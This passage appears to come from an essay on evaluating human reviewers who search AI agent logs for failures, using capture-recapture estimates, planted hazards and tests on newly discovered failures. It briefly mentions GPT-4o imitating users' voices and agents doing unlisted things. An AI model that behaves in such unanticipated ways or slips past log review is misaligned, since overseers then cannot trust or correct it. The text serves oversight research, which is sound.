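A company can use planted hazards to measure how well people search, but it also wants to know how many real hazards remain in its logs. To estimate the total, it can have two teams search the same logs, multiply the number of hazards one team finds by the number the other finds, and divide by the number found by both. Subtracting the hazards already found gives an estimate of how many remain. Caseley and colleagues applied the same formula to two companies' hazard lists. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find.

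A hypothetical set of logs contains 100 hazards, 60 of the kinds that testers train on and 40 of other kinds. Two teams search the logs separately, and each finds 57% of the hazards of the trained kinds and 18% of the others, the same rates as the construction crews.

| | Trained kinds | Other kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 34.2 | 7.2 | 41.4 |
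| Found by both | 19.5 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| Found by neither | 11.1 | 26.9 | 38.0 |

Each team finds about 41 hazards, including about 21 that both find. The estimated total is 41.4 × 41.4 ÷ 20.8, or about 82, but the true total is 100. Together the teams have found 62, so they would believe that about 20 hazards remain when there are 38. About 27 of those 38 are of kinds the teams never trained on.

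The estimate is too low because both teams find the same easy hazards. Hazards that neither team can recognize lower it further. Suppose neither team can recognize 20 of the 40 other hazards, and each finds 36% of the remaining 20. Each team still finds about 41 hazards in total, but they now have about 22 in common, and the estimate drops to 78.

Estimating the two kinds of hazard separately would solve the problem in theory, since the averages in the table give exactly 60 and 40. In practice, the teams would share only one or two of the other hazards, and the estimate would depend heavily on that small number. If each team found seven and they shared one, the estimate would be 49. If they shared two, it would be about 25, and if they shared none, the formula would divide by zero.

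Teams with different backgrounds and different lists are less likely to share blind spots, so the overlap in what they find is more informative. Planted hazards can also help estimate how many real ones the logs contain. If a team finds 6 of 20 planted hazards outside its list, its hit rate for such hazards is about 30%. If it has also reported 9 real ones, the logs probably contained about 30. This estimate is rough because finding 6 of 20 is compatible with true hit rates from 12% to 54%, which would put the total between 17 and 76. It also assumes that real hazards are as easy to find as planted ones. Even so, it gives a team that has found nine hazards reason to doubt that it has found nearly all of them.

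### Hazards that no examiner can plant

Examiners can plant only hazards that somebody already knows about, so the proposed test can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. But if testers miss 70% of hazards that an expert can describe in one sentence, there is little reason to trust them with hazards that no expert has described. They might still catch an unknown hazard that happens to be conspicuous, as GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices was. A good result supports a weaker conclusion, because the testers may be able to imagine the same hazards as the examiners. Inviting accountants, nurses or schoolteachers to propose categories would make the choice of hazards less predictable.

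Over several years, a company could also check whether the people who score well on held-out categories are the ones who later report new kinds of failure in real logs. The covert tests provided a similar check on threat image projection. However, new kinds of failure are rare, and finding one depends partly on happening to read the right log.

Another approach is to test people on newly discovered failures. Suppose one reader discovers on Monday that an agent has been doing something nobody had listed. Before telling the rest of the team, the examiner gives them the original log among 30 others and counts how many notice the failure. By Wednesday the examiner has the result and explains the failure to everyone. Because the failure and the log are both real, the hazard wasn't invented or chosen for being easy to plant, and there are no traces of editing to give it away.

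Keeping testers uninformed has drawbacks, even for two days, and would be wrong if the failure could be hurting people in the meantime. Each discovery also provides only one hazard to test with. Twenty readers' answers about one log show how noticeable that failure was, but little about how well those readers would spot another, so the examiner would have to pool many such tests over time.

Testing new recruits on old failures avoids the delay. The recruits could read logs from before a failure became known, as long as they haven't heard about it since. They are becoming more likely to have heard as companies disclose more. Anthropic, for example, is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Such reports help testers extend their lists, but they also shorten the time in which a new failure can serve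 as a test.
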